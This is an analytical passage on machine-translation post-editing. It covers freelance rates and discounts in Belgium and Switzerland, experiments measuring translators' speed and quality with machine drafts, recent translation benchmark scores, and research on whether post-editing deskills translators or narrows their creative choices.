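Girletti and Lefer surveyed a larger group of freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland in 2024, continuing into January 2025 in Switzerland. They asked what individual clients paid and received 176 valid responses from Belgium and 194 from Switzerland. The table gives average rates before any match discounts, with the number of translators in each average in brackets. The Swiss agency figures cover only agencies based in Switzerland.

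| Service | Direct clients | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, translation, per source word | €0.12 (98) | €0.10 (90) |
| Belgium, post-editing, per source word | €0.07 (7) | €0.06 (40) |
| Switzerland, translation, per line of the source text | CHF 3.31 (48) | CHF 1.94 (19) |
| Switzerland, translation, per line of the translation | CHF 3.43 (50) | CHF 2.34 (17) |
| Switzerland, post-editing, per hour | CHF 94.33 (25) | CHF 50.50 (6) |

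Belgian agencies pay about 40 percent less per word for post-editing than for translation, so a translator has to work about 1.7 times as fast to earn the same per hour. This cut is large, though much smaller than Čermoch's. Earning the same is harder than these figures suggest, because agencies also applied match discounts in 64 of the 79 post-editing arrangements that the Belgian freelancers described. The 40 percent figure may also be slightly off, because the two averages behind it come from overlapping but different groups of people.

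Belgian agencies still pay around €0.10 a word for translation, about the same as in a 2018 survey by the country's translators' association, although inflation has since reduced what that buys. Rates from direct clients fell from €0.13 to €0.12. A freelancer whose agency moves work from translation to post-editing can therefore earn 40 percent less per word even if the agency changes none of its rates. This move is common, and not only in Europe. Translators in Quebec surveyed in late 2025 generally agreed that their work had shifted from translating from scratch to post-editing (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026, *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*).

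This may help explain why surveys of rates disagree. ELIS Research's 2024 survey was the first in which most freelancers reported falling prices. In a European Language Council survey the same year, about 70 percent of 600 respondents, most of them freelancers, said their rates had risen or stayed the same. A translator whose price for each service is stable, but who does more of the cheaper one, could truthfully report either falling or stable rates.

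Most freelancers who answered, 59 of 81 in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland, considered hourly pay the most suitable method for post-editing. Belgian agencies nevertheless paid by the word in 63 of 79 arrangements. Swiss freelancers do most of their post-editing for direct clients, and they charged those clients by the hour in 44 of 62 cases. Their hourly rate was about the same as for revising a human translation. So hourly pay for post-editing is workable, at least when translators work directly for clients and can refuse a low price.

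In the SFT's 2022 survey of translators in France, which Girletti and Lefer cite in their article on teaching, 57 percent of 1,204 respondents would not take post-editing jobs, and 54 percent of those who refused gave low rates as a reason. Of the 519 who did post-edit, 61 percent charged by the word and 26 percent by the hour. The survey predates ChatGPT, and some who turned the work down then may have less choice now.

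### Satisfaction with pay

Among freelance respondents in Switzerland, 60 percent were satisfied with their income and 27 percent dissatisfied, compared with 38 and 49 percent in Belgium. The Swiss respondents had more direct clients and more experience, averaging 22 years against 16.5 for the Belgians. These differences, along with different living standards, may help explain the gap in satisfaction, but Girletti and Lefer did not test how much each factor matters.

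Respondents in Belgium and Switzerland were dissatisfied for much the same reasons. When asked about particular clients and services, they mentioned low rates 104 times, far more often than anything else, and they were broadly content with the units they charged by. This suggests that charging by the hour instead of by the word would not satisfy translators if the hourly rate were low. Several in both countries said that post-editing for agencies was not profitable. But 64 percent of the Belgians and 73 percent of the Swiss were satisfied with their work as a whole, mostly because they liked translating and the freedom of freelancing.

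These figures may be too optimistic, since the survey missed people who had already left the profession. The same problem affects ELIS Research's surveys. Its 2025 edition found that 57 percent of freelancers earned enough from their work, but 29 percent fewer freelancers responded than the year before.

In a 2024 UK survey, people who did more post-editing tended to find their pay less fair. *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses collected in August and September 2024 from 381 members of the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, almost all freelancers. Just over a quarter agreed that they were paid fairly for the job, given their experience, and about half disagreed. The average score was 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5. Post-editing made up 23.5 percent of the average respondent's work, though a third did none.

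This is a correlation, and dependence on agencies could explain part of it. Respondents with more direct clients thought their pay was fairer and were also less willing to post-edit. Sakamoto and colleagues compared two factors at a time, so they cannot separate the effect of post-editing from that of working for agencies. The respondents were also experienced, with an average age of 54, and many could remember what agencies paid before post-editing became routine.

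Sakamoto and colleagues found seven measures that were negatively linked to the amount of post-editing people did. The strongest link was with job fit, the feeling that one's work makes adequate use of one's skills. People who post-edited more also reported poorer relations with those who gave them work, less control over their work and lower general wellbeing. Fairness of pay had the weakest link, but low pay still led some people to consider leaving. Of the 212 people who added comments, 30 were thinking of changing career, and 13 of those 30 blamed low rates or income.

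## Speed, effort and errors in controlled experiments

A post-editing discount is fair only if the machine's draft cuts the translator's time by at least the same percentage. Agencies and translators each have a stake in how much time it saves, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments where researchers time professionals working with and without machine output.

### Four translators at a Swiss bank

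Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues (2019), in *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, tested the four in-house translators of Migros Bank in Zurich. Five of the six researchers worked for TextShuttle, a translation technology company, and the sixth worked for the bank. Two of the translators worked from German into French and two into Italian. All four had already post-edited the output of the same neural system for three months.

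Each translator spent an hour on each of four banking texts of about 1,000 words. For two texts, they used their usual software with the bank's translation memory and term database. For the other two, the software also inserted a machine draft wherever the memory had no match of 80 percent or better. The experiment therefore measured what machine translation adds to these tools, which is a harder test than comparing it with translating from scratch.

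Average output into French rose 60 percent, from 585 to 934 words an hour. Output into Italian rose 9 percent, from 453 to 495, which could easily be due to chance. Individual results varied much more than these averages suggest. The table shows each translator's average over two hours with a draft and over two hours without one. These translators were salaried, so the last column shows what share of the full rate a freelancer with the same speeds would need to charge to earn as much per hour with a draft as without one.

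| Translator | Words an hour without draft | With draft | Change | Price needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | 576 | 756 | +31% | 76% |
| French 2 | 594 | 1,112 | +87% | 53% |
| Italian 1 | 394 | 521 | +32% | 76% |
| Italian 2 | 511 | 469 | −8% | 109% |

The Italian translator who slowed down scored 5.5 out of 6 for quality on all four texts, well above the average. Läubli and colleagues suggest that machine translation may help less when a translator aims for the highest quality. They also point out that the Italian system was trained on about half as much banking text as the French one. Each person worked for only two hours in each condition, so an easy or difficult text could also account for much of a change in speed. The first French translator worked at 910 words an hour with a draft of one text and 603 with a draft of the next.

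University lecturers in translation scored the texts without knowing which had started from a machine draft. Overall, they gave the two kinds of French translation the same score and rated the post-edited Italian translations very slightly higher than the Italian ones done without a machine draft. In both languages, the post-edited texts scored a quarter of a point lower for cohesion, or how well the sentences connect.

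### Thirteen models and 300 freelancers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, with language models. Merali recruited 300 translators with at least a year of professional experience through the online marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr. A third translated from English into Spanish, a third into Hindi and a third into Arabic. Each translated one text without help and then five more, either with one of 13 language models or with none. The texts were single paragraphs of roughly 70 to 115 words, including summaries of economics papers, a parliamentary question and a piece of fiction.

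Translators without a model took ten minutes per text on average, and those with one took just under seven, a saving of 31 percent. Three experienced professionals graded every translation on a seven-point scale. The average grade was 4.51 without a model and 4.71 with one. This small difference became statistically significant only after Merali allowed for differences between the languages and texts. Translations into Arabic scored about 1.7 points lower than those into Spanish, whether or not the translator had a model.

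The 31 percent figure is less precise than the size of the experiment suggests, because only 108 of the 1,500 translations, by about 22 translators, were done without a model. Merali's standard error implies a true saving of between about 14 and 48 percent. Even this range is probably too narrow, since the calculation treats one person's five translations as if five different people had produced them. If any of these 22 people secretly used a translation tool at home, the true saving is larger.

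Merali had more data for the comparison between models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut translation time by 12 percent and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. It also raised earnings per minute by 16 percent, but this depended on how Merali paid people. They received $10 for the set of texts and $2 for each translation graded six or higher, however long they took, so they kept the full benefit of working faster, unlike freelancers whose agencies lower the price for post-editing.

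For each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model, translators who had been slower than average on the unaided text cut their time by 21 percent, and the faster ones by 5 percent. Merali calls the two groups low-skilled and high-skilled, but they were divided only by speed, and a slow translator may just be careful. In ALPAC's 1966 experiment, the slowest translators also worked faster with machine drafts, while the fastest worked more slowly. If this pattern holds in ordinary work, a uniform discount for using machine drafts hurts fast translators most, because the drafts save them the least time.

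### Highlighting likely errors

Post-editors spend much of their time looking for mistakes, so software that pointed to them might save more time. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 42 professional translators. Of these, 24 post-edited Italian or Dutch translations of the same 64 short English documents, which were medical abstracts and social media posts totalling about 8,700 words. The drafts came from NLLB, an open translation system.

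Some translators saw no highlights. Others saw highlights on words that a trained quality estimation program had marked, or on words with high uncertainty in the translation system's output. A final group saw highlights on passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed when editing the same drafts. Those highlights were about as good as any that software could be expected to produce.

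None of these highlights made the translators reliably faster, not even the ones derived from other professionals' edits. Editing time depended far more on the individual translator and the segment. A statistical model that included both explained 93 percent of the variation in editing time, compared with 41 percent without them.

On medical abstracts, two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights than when they later worked without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators stop to check highlighted medical terms but can fix awkward slang on the spot.

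Highlights did help with serious errors. The researchers planted 13 such errors in the drafts, for example by negating a statement or changing a number, and translators who saw highlights edited 16 to 20 percent more of them. Yet most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called them "more of an eye distraction".

The highlights also changed how much people edited. Italian translators changed about 5 percent of the text without highlights and 12 to 16 percent with them, while Dutch translators changed 14 percent without them and 9 to 11 percent with them. If a freelancer is paid by the amount edited, an agency's decision to turn on highlights could therefore raise or lower the fee for the same draft.

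Six other translators for each language then judged a sample of the texts and found that post-editing had greatly improved them. Scores from XCOMET, an automatic scorer, showed no improvement in the medical abstracts. An agency that relied on such a program could wrongly conclude that its post-editors were not improving the texts.

Neither Sarti and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues asked anyone to translate from scratch. Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment used a much newer model, GPT-5.3, but the 33.8 percent gain they measured was over post-editing with an ordinary chatbot. Merali's is therefore the most recent of these experiments to compare translators with and without machine help, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

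### How good the drafts are now

Machine translation has improved a good deal since Merali's experiment. WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, runs a contest in which people judge the output of dozens of systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. For most languages, professional translators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers deliberately picked difficult news articles, social media posts and speech. The table shows average scores for eight of the languages, all translated from English.

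| Into | Best machine system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

The strongest system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. But the human translations were a modest benchmark. Kocmi and colleagues caution that professionals produced them with less checking than a published book or a sworn translation gets. Agreement between the judges was also low, at 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best system scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, which suggests a problem with the translations, the judging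 or both. The scores also can't be compared across languages, because different people gave them.

Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because the systems usually worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. Fiction got the highest scores. The best results for translation into Russian were 95 for fiction, 84 for both news and social media, and 77 for speech. However, the English fiction was an amateur story from the internet, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Judges who look for errors may also not penalise a translation that has lost the author's voice.

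Human translations will be harder to use as a benchmark. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to encourage translators to post-edit machine output when preparing the human translations, and to provide none for many language pairs.

*Hy-MT3*, a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, tested the newest models on the 2026 contest's texts, with language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 89 out of 100, and Microsoft Translator, a conventional online service, scored 67. DeepSeek's model came first with 93, but it was also one of the two judges. A different judge scored it level with models from two other Chinese companies, so these results don't reliably rank the top models.

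The gap between the leading models and the conventional service matters far more to a post-editor, and it was wider for less widely supported languages. In translation between Mandarin and five languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92 and Microsoft Translator scored 56. A post-editing rate that suits drafts from one would be badly wrong for drafts from the other.

Tencent also tested its best model on 5,000 samples of real-world text. Software judges found nothing wrong with 41 percent of the translations and rated only 2 percent as poor. But they found at least one mistranslation in 32 percent, a terminology problem in 18 percent and something missing or added in 5.5 percent. The model's average score was 91, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 92.5. Scores varied little by subject, from about 90 for education to 93 for technology, with law and medicine near the top. These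 are a developer's figures for its own product.

The drafts in these results need few corrections but must be checked in full, because a third of the samples contain a mistranslation and an editor cannot tell in advance which ones. The time spent typing therefore falls much more than the time spent reading. AI tools still translate text in pictures poorly. When one program read the words off an image and another translated them, the best system scored 52 out of 100 on a separate test.

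### Why the measured gains differ

The experiments' results differ partly because they compare post-editing with different things. Läubli and colleagues let translators keep their translation memory and term database. Sarti and colleagues built a plain editing tool without a memory, glossary or spellchecker, so that no translator would benefit from already knowing the tool. A study that removes such tools and compares post-editing with translating from scratch overstates the benefit of the machine draft, because a memory or glossary would have supplied some of the same words.

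The interface can reverse a result. In Krings's study of appliance manuals, summarised by Läubli and colleagues, post-editing an early system's output on paper took 7 percent less time than translating on paper, but on a computer it took 20 percent more. Results also vary with the kind of text. With later statistical systems, researchers measured time savings of up to 40 percent on film subtitles and software. In literary translation, the gain was 18 percent with a statistical system and 36 percent with a neural one.

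The experiments also miss some of the checking. At Migros Bank, the translators had an hour per text and knew they would probably not finish, so the measurements leave out the final read-through of a complete translation. Merali's paragraphs were too short to raise questions of consistency, such as whether a part has the same name on page 3 and page 40. Sarti and colleagues timed whole documents but removed any pause longer than five minutes, to exclude breaks. This would also exclude a six-minute pause to read about a drug, though their findings were the same when they kept the long pauses.

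Tasks that a draft cannot speed up reduce the gain further. In the 11-hour job from the previous section, saving 31 percent of the ten hours spent translating cuts the total time by 28 percent.

### Fatigue, practice and pay

The translators at Migros Bank worked for four hours with breaks, and Merali's participants for about an hour. The main part of Sarti and colleagues' experiment ran over two weeks, but 8,700 words is only a few days' work for a full-time translator. So these experiments can't show whether someone who checks smooth drafts all day for months begins to miss more errors. Researchers could test this by planting errors in drafts, as Sarti and colleagues did, and comparing how many the same people miss in their first week and six months later.

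Practice could improve or worsen the results. Translators may learn which mistakes a system tends to make and check for those first, but that knowledge becomes less useful when the agency changes systems. They may also come to trust the drafts too much.

Pay in these experiments also differed from pay in the market. The bank's translators drew salaries, and Merali paid a bonus for high grades. Nobody had to correct a draft at half the usual price per word, where extra care lowers the hourly rate. The finding that quality holds up under post-editing may therefore not apply to freelancers who have to hurry to make up for a discount.

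Judging translation quality is also slow, which limits what researchers can learn about it. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares several systems and two groups of post-editors on scientific abstracts, but people marked errors by hand in only about twenty texts, leaving out several hundred others.

### Whether the gains cover the discounts

Merali's average time saving of 31 percent would just cover a 30 percent price cut, the largest the French translators' society gives for full post-editing. It would not cover the 40 percent cut typical of Belgian agencies, or the halved rates some translators described to the Financial Times. At Migros Bank, only one of the four translators worked fast enough with a draft to earn more per hour after a 40 percent cut, and none fast enough to do so after a 50 percent cut.

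Today's models are better than any that Merali tested. If Merali's trend continued, a model trained with ten times the computing power of the typical one in the experiment would save translators about 40 percent of their time, so the Belgian discount may now be close to fair for straightforward texts. This is a rough guess, because the trend comes from very short texts and from models whose computing power varied by only a little more than a factor of a hundred.

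No average saving in these experiments came near the 70 percent cut that Petr Čermoch described for subtitles.

An average can also hide individual losses. If Migros Bank's translators had been freelancers paid a single discounted rate, the second French translator, who nearly doubled their speed, might have benefited. The second Italian translator, whose work the lecturers rated highly, would have needed more than the full rate to earn the same per hour.

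## Whether post-editing deskills translators

Translators who say that post-editing deskills them can mean four things. The task may require less skill than translating from scratch. People who mostly post-edit may lose the ability to translate without a machine draft. The draft may narrow their choices, making finished translations plainer and more alike. Or translators may use as much skill as ever but earn less for it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because they call for different responses. A lower rate would be fair if the work were easier, but not if only the pay had changed, and a higher rate would not restore a lost ability.

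### Braverman on the loss of craft

The idea that employers use technology to reduce skill owes most to Harry Braverman, an American publisher who had trained as a coppersmith. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he began with the fact that an employer who hires someone for a day buys their time, not a fixed amount of work. Profit depends on how much the worker gets done, and a craftsman is hard to hurry because nobody else knows how long the job should take.

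In the early 1900s Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", proposed that managers study a craft and write down what its workers knew. Managers would then move the planning into an office and tell each worker exactly what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, and argued that it took the skill out of one trade after another.

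Splitting up a job also makes it cheaper, as the English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in the 1830s. Suppose only three hours of a ten-hour job need a craftsman who earns $48 an hour. If the craftsman does everything, the job costs $480. If the employer hires someone at $20 an hour for the other seven hours, it costs $284. The craftsman now has only three hours of work, and the newcomer never learns the whole trade. Braverman's critics replied that he underestimated workers' resistance and the new skills workers need to use new machines.

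Post-editing resembles Taylor's system of management in some ways. The agency chooses the model, its instructions and the score above which no human checks a sentence, and its translation memories store translators' knowledge in a form it can reuse. But Taylor's managers kept the judgement for themselves and left the routine work to the workers, whereas in post-editing the translator has to judge whether the machine's sentence is right.

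The Financial Times newsletter contrasts translators with software developers, who gained more time to solve problems when AI took over typing code. For translators, AI took over the problem-solving itself, working out how to convey meaning in another language, and left what one of the newsletter's writers calls a more routine and fragmented job. This is close to Braverman's view, but it assumes that checking is routine, and many translators disagree.

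### Moorkens on digital Taylorism

Moorkens (2020), in *A tiny cog in a large machine*, applied Taylor's ideas to large translation companies. Translators have used computers for decades, but they usually worked through a whole text in order. To save time and money, some companies have begun to split the work into small pieces, define each step rigidly and monitor how people carry it out. This is most common on online platforms and in subtitling, where clients want the text almost at once. Each person does a small, standard piece, so the company can replace anyone without disrupting the rest of the work.

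A later article, *Are working systems making the audiovisual translation industry less sustainable?* (Moorkens, 2021), explains why freelancers may fare worse under this system than Taylor's factory workers. Taylor assumed that money was enough to motivate people, and fast workers in his factories were supposed to earn a bonus. A freelancer is instead rewarded by being kept on for the next project. The company also avoids paying for pensions, social security and office space, and can change freelancers' conditions without asking them.

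Moorkens then turns to job satisfaction. According to the psychologist Frederick Herzberg, poor pay, insecurity and bad working conditions make people dissatisfied, but fixing them does not motivate anyone. Motivation comes from achievement, recognition, variety, pride in the work and the chance to develop. Someone who corrects forty subtitles from the middle of a film gets little of this. Moorkens accepts that such work suits some part-time translators, and that a company that gave it up alone could lose business to cheaper rivals. But he argues that companies would benefit in the long run from keeping translators motivated.

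Moorkens describes a way of organising work that can exist with or without machine translation. A freelancer who translates twelve subtitles from scratch on a platform that records every pause is doing Taylorised work, while one who post-edits a whole manual for a direct client at an hourly rate is not.

### Whether the task needs less skill

Post-editing requires less writing than translating from scratch. In *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022), four professional literary translators working on a short story pressed about 91 keys per paragraph when they post-edited and 194 when they translated from scratch.

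Drafts also seem to help weaker translators most. In Merali's experiment, the slower translators saved more time than the faster ones. *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?* (Guerberof-Arenas, Valdez and Dorst, 2024) reports a similar result for errors. Eleven master's students at two Dutch universities translated or post-edited three very short pieces by Ernest Hemingway, and an experienced literary translator marked the mistakes. The students made significantly fewer mistakes when they corrected a draft from DeepL, an online translation service, than when they translated from scratch.

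In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, reviewers gave professionals' post-edited text two to three times as many error points as the text they had translated from scratch. A machine draft may therefore bring people's work closer to its own quality, which helps students and holds back experienced translators. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different texts and systems.

If post-editing takes less skill than translating, an agency can get a passable result from a less skilled translator. This agrees with what translators told the Financial Times. Many experienced translators said they refused post-editing work, and as they left the market, people with less skill and experience took their place.

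Translators reply that a passable translation may still be wrong, and that checking it takes at least as much expertise as translating. Mark Rawson, the translator in Taiwan, told the newspaper that a thorough check means reading the original and the machine's version at the same time and questioning both. *Technology adoption among Danish translators* (Flanagan, Dam Jensen and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Félix do Carmo which found that post-editors have to handle three documents at once under time pressure, although companies promote the work as quick and simple revision. It also cites focus groups at the European Commission and a British agency, where translators disagreed about how useful machine translation was but agreed that using it well took skill.

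The argument that post-editing still takes skill becomes stronger as drafts improve, because the errors that remain in a good draft, such as a missing "not" in a smooth sentence, take the most knowledge to find.

Measurements of effort are harder to interpret. In the short-story experiment, translators paused for more than a second about 10 times per paragraph when post-editing and 13 times when translating from scratch. Researchers usually interpret fewer pauses as less mental effort, yet these translators felt that post-editing took more effort. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest that enjoyable work may feel easier than it is, and that translators paused more when working from scratch because they were thinking harder to find a more creative solution. If so, post-editing saved effort partly by reducing this creative thinking.

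Overall, post-editing seems to lower the skill needed to produce a translation that looks finished, but not the skill needed to produce a correct one. Clients who buy translations because they cannot read both languages will struggle to tell the difference, so translators may be paid only for the lower level of skill.

### Creativity in two short stories

Literary translation is the best place to check whether post-editing narrows translators' choices, because fiction gives them so many. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral ran their first experiment in 2020, with a short English story translated into Catalan. The version translated from scratch scored highest for creativity, followed by the post-edited version and then the unedited machine version. But only one reviewer judged the texts, and the story depended more on action than on style.

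The second experiment used *2BR02B*, a science fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut. Two professionals translated it into Catalan and two into Dutch. In each pair, one translated the first half from scratch and post-edited the second half, and the other did the reverse. The drafts they post-edited came from neural systems trained on novels. Five other literary translators then reviewed the versions without knowing how they were produced.

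The researchers had marked 185 places in the story that posed a problem for a translator, such as an idiom, a pun or a piece of slang. The reviewers counted how often each version solved the problem with something other than a literal translation, for example by swapping one metaphor for another. They also gave each error 1, 5 or 15 points according to its severity, and noted unusually good solutions, which the researchers called kudos. The formula combines the two:

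creativity score = 100 × (creative solutions ÷ 185 − (error points − kudos) ÷ words in the story)

The story has 2,548 words. Its Catalan translation from scratch had 82 creative solutions, 31 error points and 5 kudos. That gives it 44 for novelty minus 1 for errors, a final score of 43.

| Version | Creative solutions | Error points | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, from scratch | 82 | 31 | 43 |
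| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 33 |
| Catalan, unedited machine draft | 15 | 416 | −8 |
| Dutch, from scratch | 79 | 75 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 25 |
| Dutch, unedited machine draft | 26 | 528 | −7 |

The machine drafts were often too literal. The Dutch system translated "Good gravy, no!" as an exclamation about meat sauce. In Catalan, the machine translated "in my shoes" literally in the question "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The post-editor changed this to a natural phrase, "in my place", but dropped the negative, which the machine had translated correctly, so the character now asks who *would* be happy. The reviewers counted the new phrase as a creative solution and marked the missing negative as an error.

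Translators said in interviews that the machine draft worked like a "corset" and that it was difficult to step away from a version that was already there. One thought readers would find their post-edited and unaided work identical, but the reviewers were surprised to learn that the same people had produced both. The Dutch post-edited version stayed closer to the machine draft than the Catalan one and scored lower.

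Four translators are a very small sample, and at least two of them had never post-edited before. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a sentence contained an error, though they all ranked the versions in the same order. The students who translated Hemingway showed the same pattern with a later system, finding creative solutions to 30 percent of the problems when translating from scratch and 22 percent when post-editing. *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (2020) summarises an earlier experiment in which six professionals worked faster with a neural draft but still preferred translating from scratch because they felt less constrained.

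### Texts that resemble each other

If post-editing narrows translators' choices, the effect should also appear in ordinary texts without wordplay. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited and from-scratch translations of news and subtitles in several language pairs. One measure of variety was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In every comparison, the post-edited texts scored lower than the translations from scratch, by 1 to 5 percent, and the raw machine output scored lower still, by 3 to 11 percent.

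Machine translation systems tend to use the most common translation of a word, and editors leave it because it is not wrong. If a system always writes "important" where ten translators would have varied between "major", "significant" and "key", ten post-editors will mostly keep "important". Post-edited texts also had a smaller share of words that carry content, and their sentences were usually closer in length to those of the original.

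Neural drafts were more accurate than those of the older statistical systems, but they led to less varied post-edited texts.

The differences were small, and readers may not notice them. Toral cites a study in which neither translation students nor a computer program could pick out the post-edited texts among Dutch news translations. But in another, readers of a software manual rated the post-edited version higher for accuracy and the human translation higher for style, and 63 percent preferred the human one. Some of Toral's data came from volunteer translators, whose work may differ from that of professionals for reasons unrelated to post-editing.

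Uniform wording is sometimes useful. The owner of a machine wants the manual to use the same word for a valve throughout, but that uniformity would spoil a novel or an advertisement. A translator who wanted a fresher word in a report has also lost a choice, even if no reader complains.

### Narrowed choices with language models

Language models translate idioms less literally than the systems in these experiments did, so they may constrain translators less. Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025), in *Extending CREAMT*, adapted the creativity test for language models. Four professional literary translators worked on a passage from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, from English into Italian. Each translated one part from scratch and corrected three language models' drafts of the other parts.

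Translations post-edited from GPT-4's drafts scored 26.5 percent for creativity, about the same as the 25.5 percent for translations from scratch. Those that started from drafts by GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 20.1 percent. Post-editing GPT-4's drafts took 64 minutes in total, compared with 116 minutes for translating from scratch, not counting the time translators spent reading the text beforehand.

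Part of the reason may be that the translators rewrote so much. By the edit-rate measure that some agencies use to set pay, they changed 54 percent of GPT-4's text. Some of the invention came from repairing the models' failures. For "pleeblands", Atwood's name for the cities where ordinary people live, a small model wrote *le plebe*, and the post-editor had to make up a word, *plebelandia*. A freelancer paid half the usual rate to correct a draft has a strong reason to rewrite less. *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), a study of 30 professionals who corrected ChatGPT's translations of literary prose, found that some changed little or nothing because they were satisfied with the output.

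The creativity score in the Italian experiment is also weaker evidence than the earlier score. Castaldo and colleagues judged quality with COMET, an automatic metric, instead of having reviewers mark errors. All four versions scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on COMET, so the creativity score mostly reflects the number of creative solutions.

A later experiment casts doubt on automatic metrics for this purpose. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 keen readers to compare two English versions of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. One was the published human translation, and a pipeline of language models drafted, reviewed and revised the other with no human editor. Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 side-by-side comparisons of short passages, but every automatic metric scored the machine translation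 higher.

The same readers had a much weaker preference after reading each version straight through, about thirty pages at a time. They chose the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could be due to chance, and correctly identified the machine version in only 17 of 30. The quality of the machine translation also varied more within a single book. A post-editor of such a draft would have to find the flat passages among the good ones, with little help from software.

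Texts based on machine drafts can remain alike even when different people edit them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited drafts written by a language model to match their own writing style. Each person's edited texts resembled other participants' edited texts more than that person's unaided writing. The study looked at original writing, whereas a translator is supposed to convey the author's voice, but the result suggests that better drafts have not removed the effect that Toral measured.

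One small experiment suggests that a literary translator with enough time can be as inventive with a good draft as without one. No comparable test covers translators who post-edit with a language model at a discounted rate, the condition most likely to narrow their choices.

### Whether translators lose the ability to translate

Paul Kussmaul, a German translation scholar, described creative translation as a process of understanding the text, searching for ideas, finding a solution and judging it. Post-editing gives translators plenty of practice in understanding and judging, but much less in searching for a solution. If abilities fade without practice, someone who post-edits for years might still be good at spotting mistakes but have become slow or unimaginative when translating from scratch.

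To test whether post-editing deskills translators, researchers would have to measure the same translators' unaided work over time. The experiments on speed lasted between a few hours and two weeks, which is far too short. The Hemingway experiment tested students on the first and last days of a course in translation technology. The share of problems they solved creatively rose from 24 to 26 percent, which could be chance. On a seven-point scale, the reviewer rated five students the same as before, four a point lower and two a point higher. One university course cannot show what years of post-editing would do to a professional, and these students were still learning to translate.

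Medicine provides a better model, in a study that measured what people can do when the tool is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started to use AI software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from about 28 percent to 22 percent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

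A version for translators could begin when an agency is about to move its freelancers to post-editing. Each would translate a few short texts from scratch at the start and again after six months, a year and two years. The texts would be new each time, and half the group would receive them in the opposite order, so that an easier text wouldn't be mistaken for an improvement in skill. Reviewers would mark the translations without knowing who wrote them or when. The translators would also correct drafts with planted errors, to test whether their checking improves while their drafting declines.

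A comparison group that kept translating from scratch would be hard to find, because many freelancers already use machine translation privately. Researchers could instead record how much of each person's work is post-editing and see whether skills change most among those who do the most of it. They would also have to keep following people who leave the trade, or the results would describe only those who coped well enough to stay.

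### Skills that translators say they gain

Some translators say that working with machines has added to their skills. After the course, four of the eleven students said they felt more confident, and seven said they were more aware of what they were doing or of common machine translation mistakes. Two said they now edited more freely. A professional in the Vonnegut experiment admitted that the machine had produced a good solution that "maybe I wouldn't have thought of". In a 2023 survey of 103 Polish translators that Flanagan and colleagues cite, about a third said translation software had improved their proofreading, and about a third said it let them take on more varied projects. The question covered translation software in general, not post-editing specifically.

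These gains are plausible, because it is useful to know how a particular system fails, and no translator needed to know this thirty years ago. But students may overestimate their own skill. Those who said they had gained confidence belonged to a group that made more post-editing errors after the course than before it. Some of the freer edits were mistakes, since the students joined or split sentences whose length was part of Hemingway's style. The last test was ungraded and fell on the final day of the course, so haste may also explain the extra errors.

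The gains also depend on the kind of work a translator gets. In research by Herbert and colleagues, summarised by Flanagan and colleagues, translators wanted variety but found that automated workflows confined them to narrow specialisms. Someone who translates only one client's software menus will learn little beyond that client's terms.

### Skill that earns less

The evidence that post-editing lowers translators' pay is stronger than the evidence that it erodes their skills. The usual discount for post-editing in Belgium is larger than the time saving Merali measured, so the same translator earns less per hour for post-editing than for translating, unless newer models have closed the gap.

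The Financial Times reports that the pay of employed translators and interpreters in the US, relative to the average for the whole economy, peaked around 2010, when Google Translate was becoming popular. It also reports that their typical wages are now consistently below that average for the first time. These figures alone cannot show whether the work needs less skill or employers simply value it less. They also leave out freelancers.

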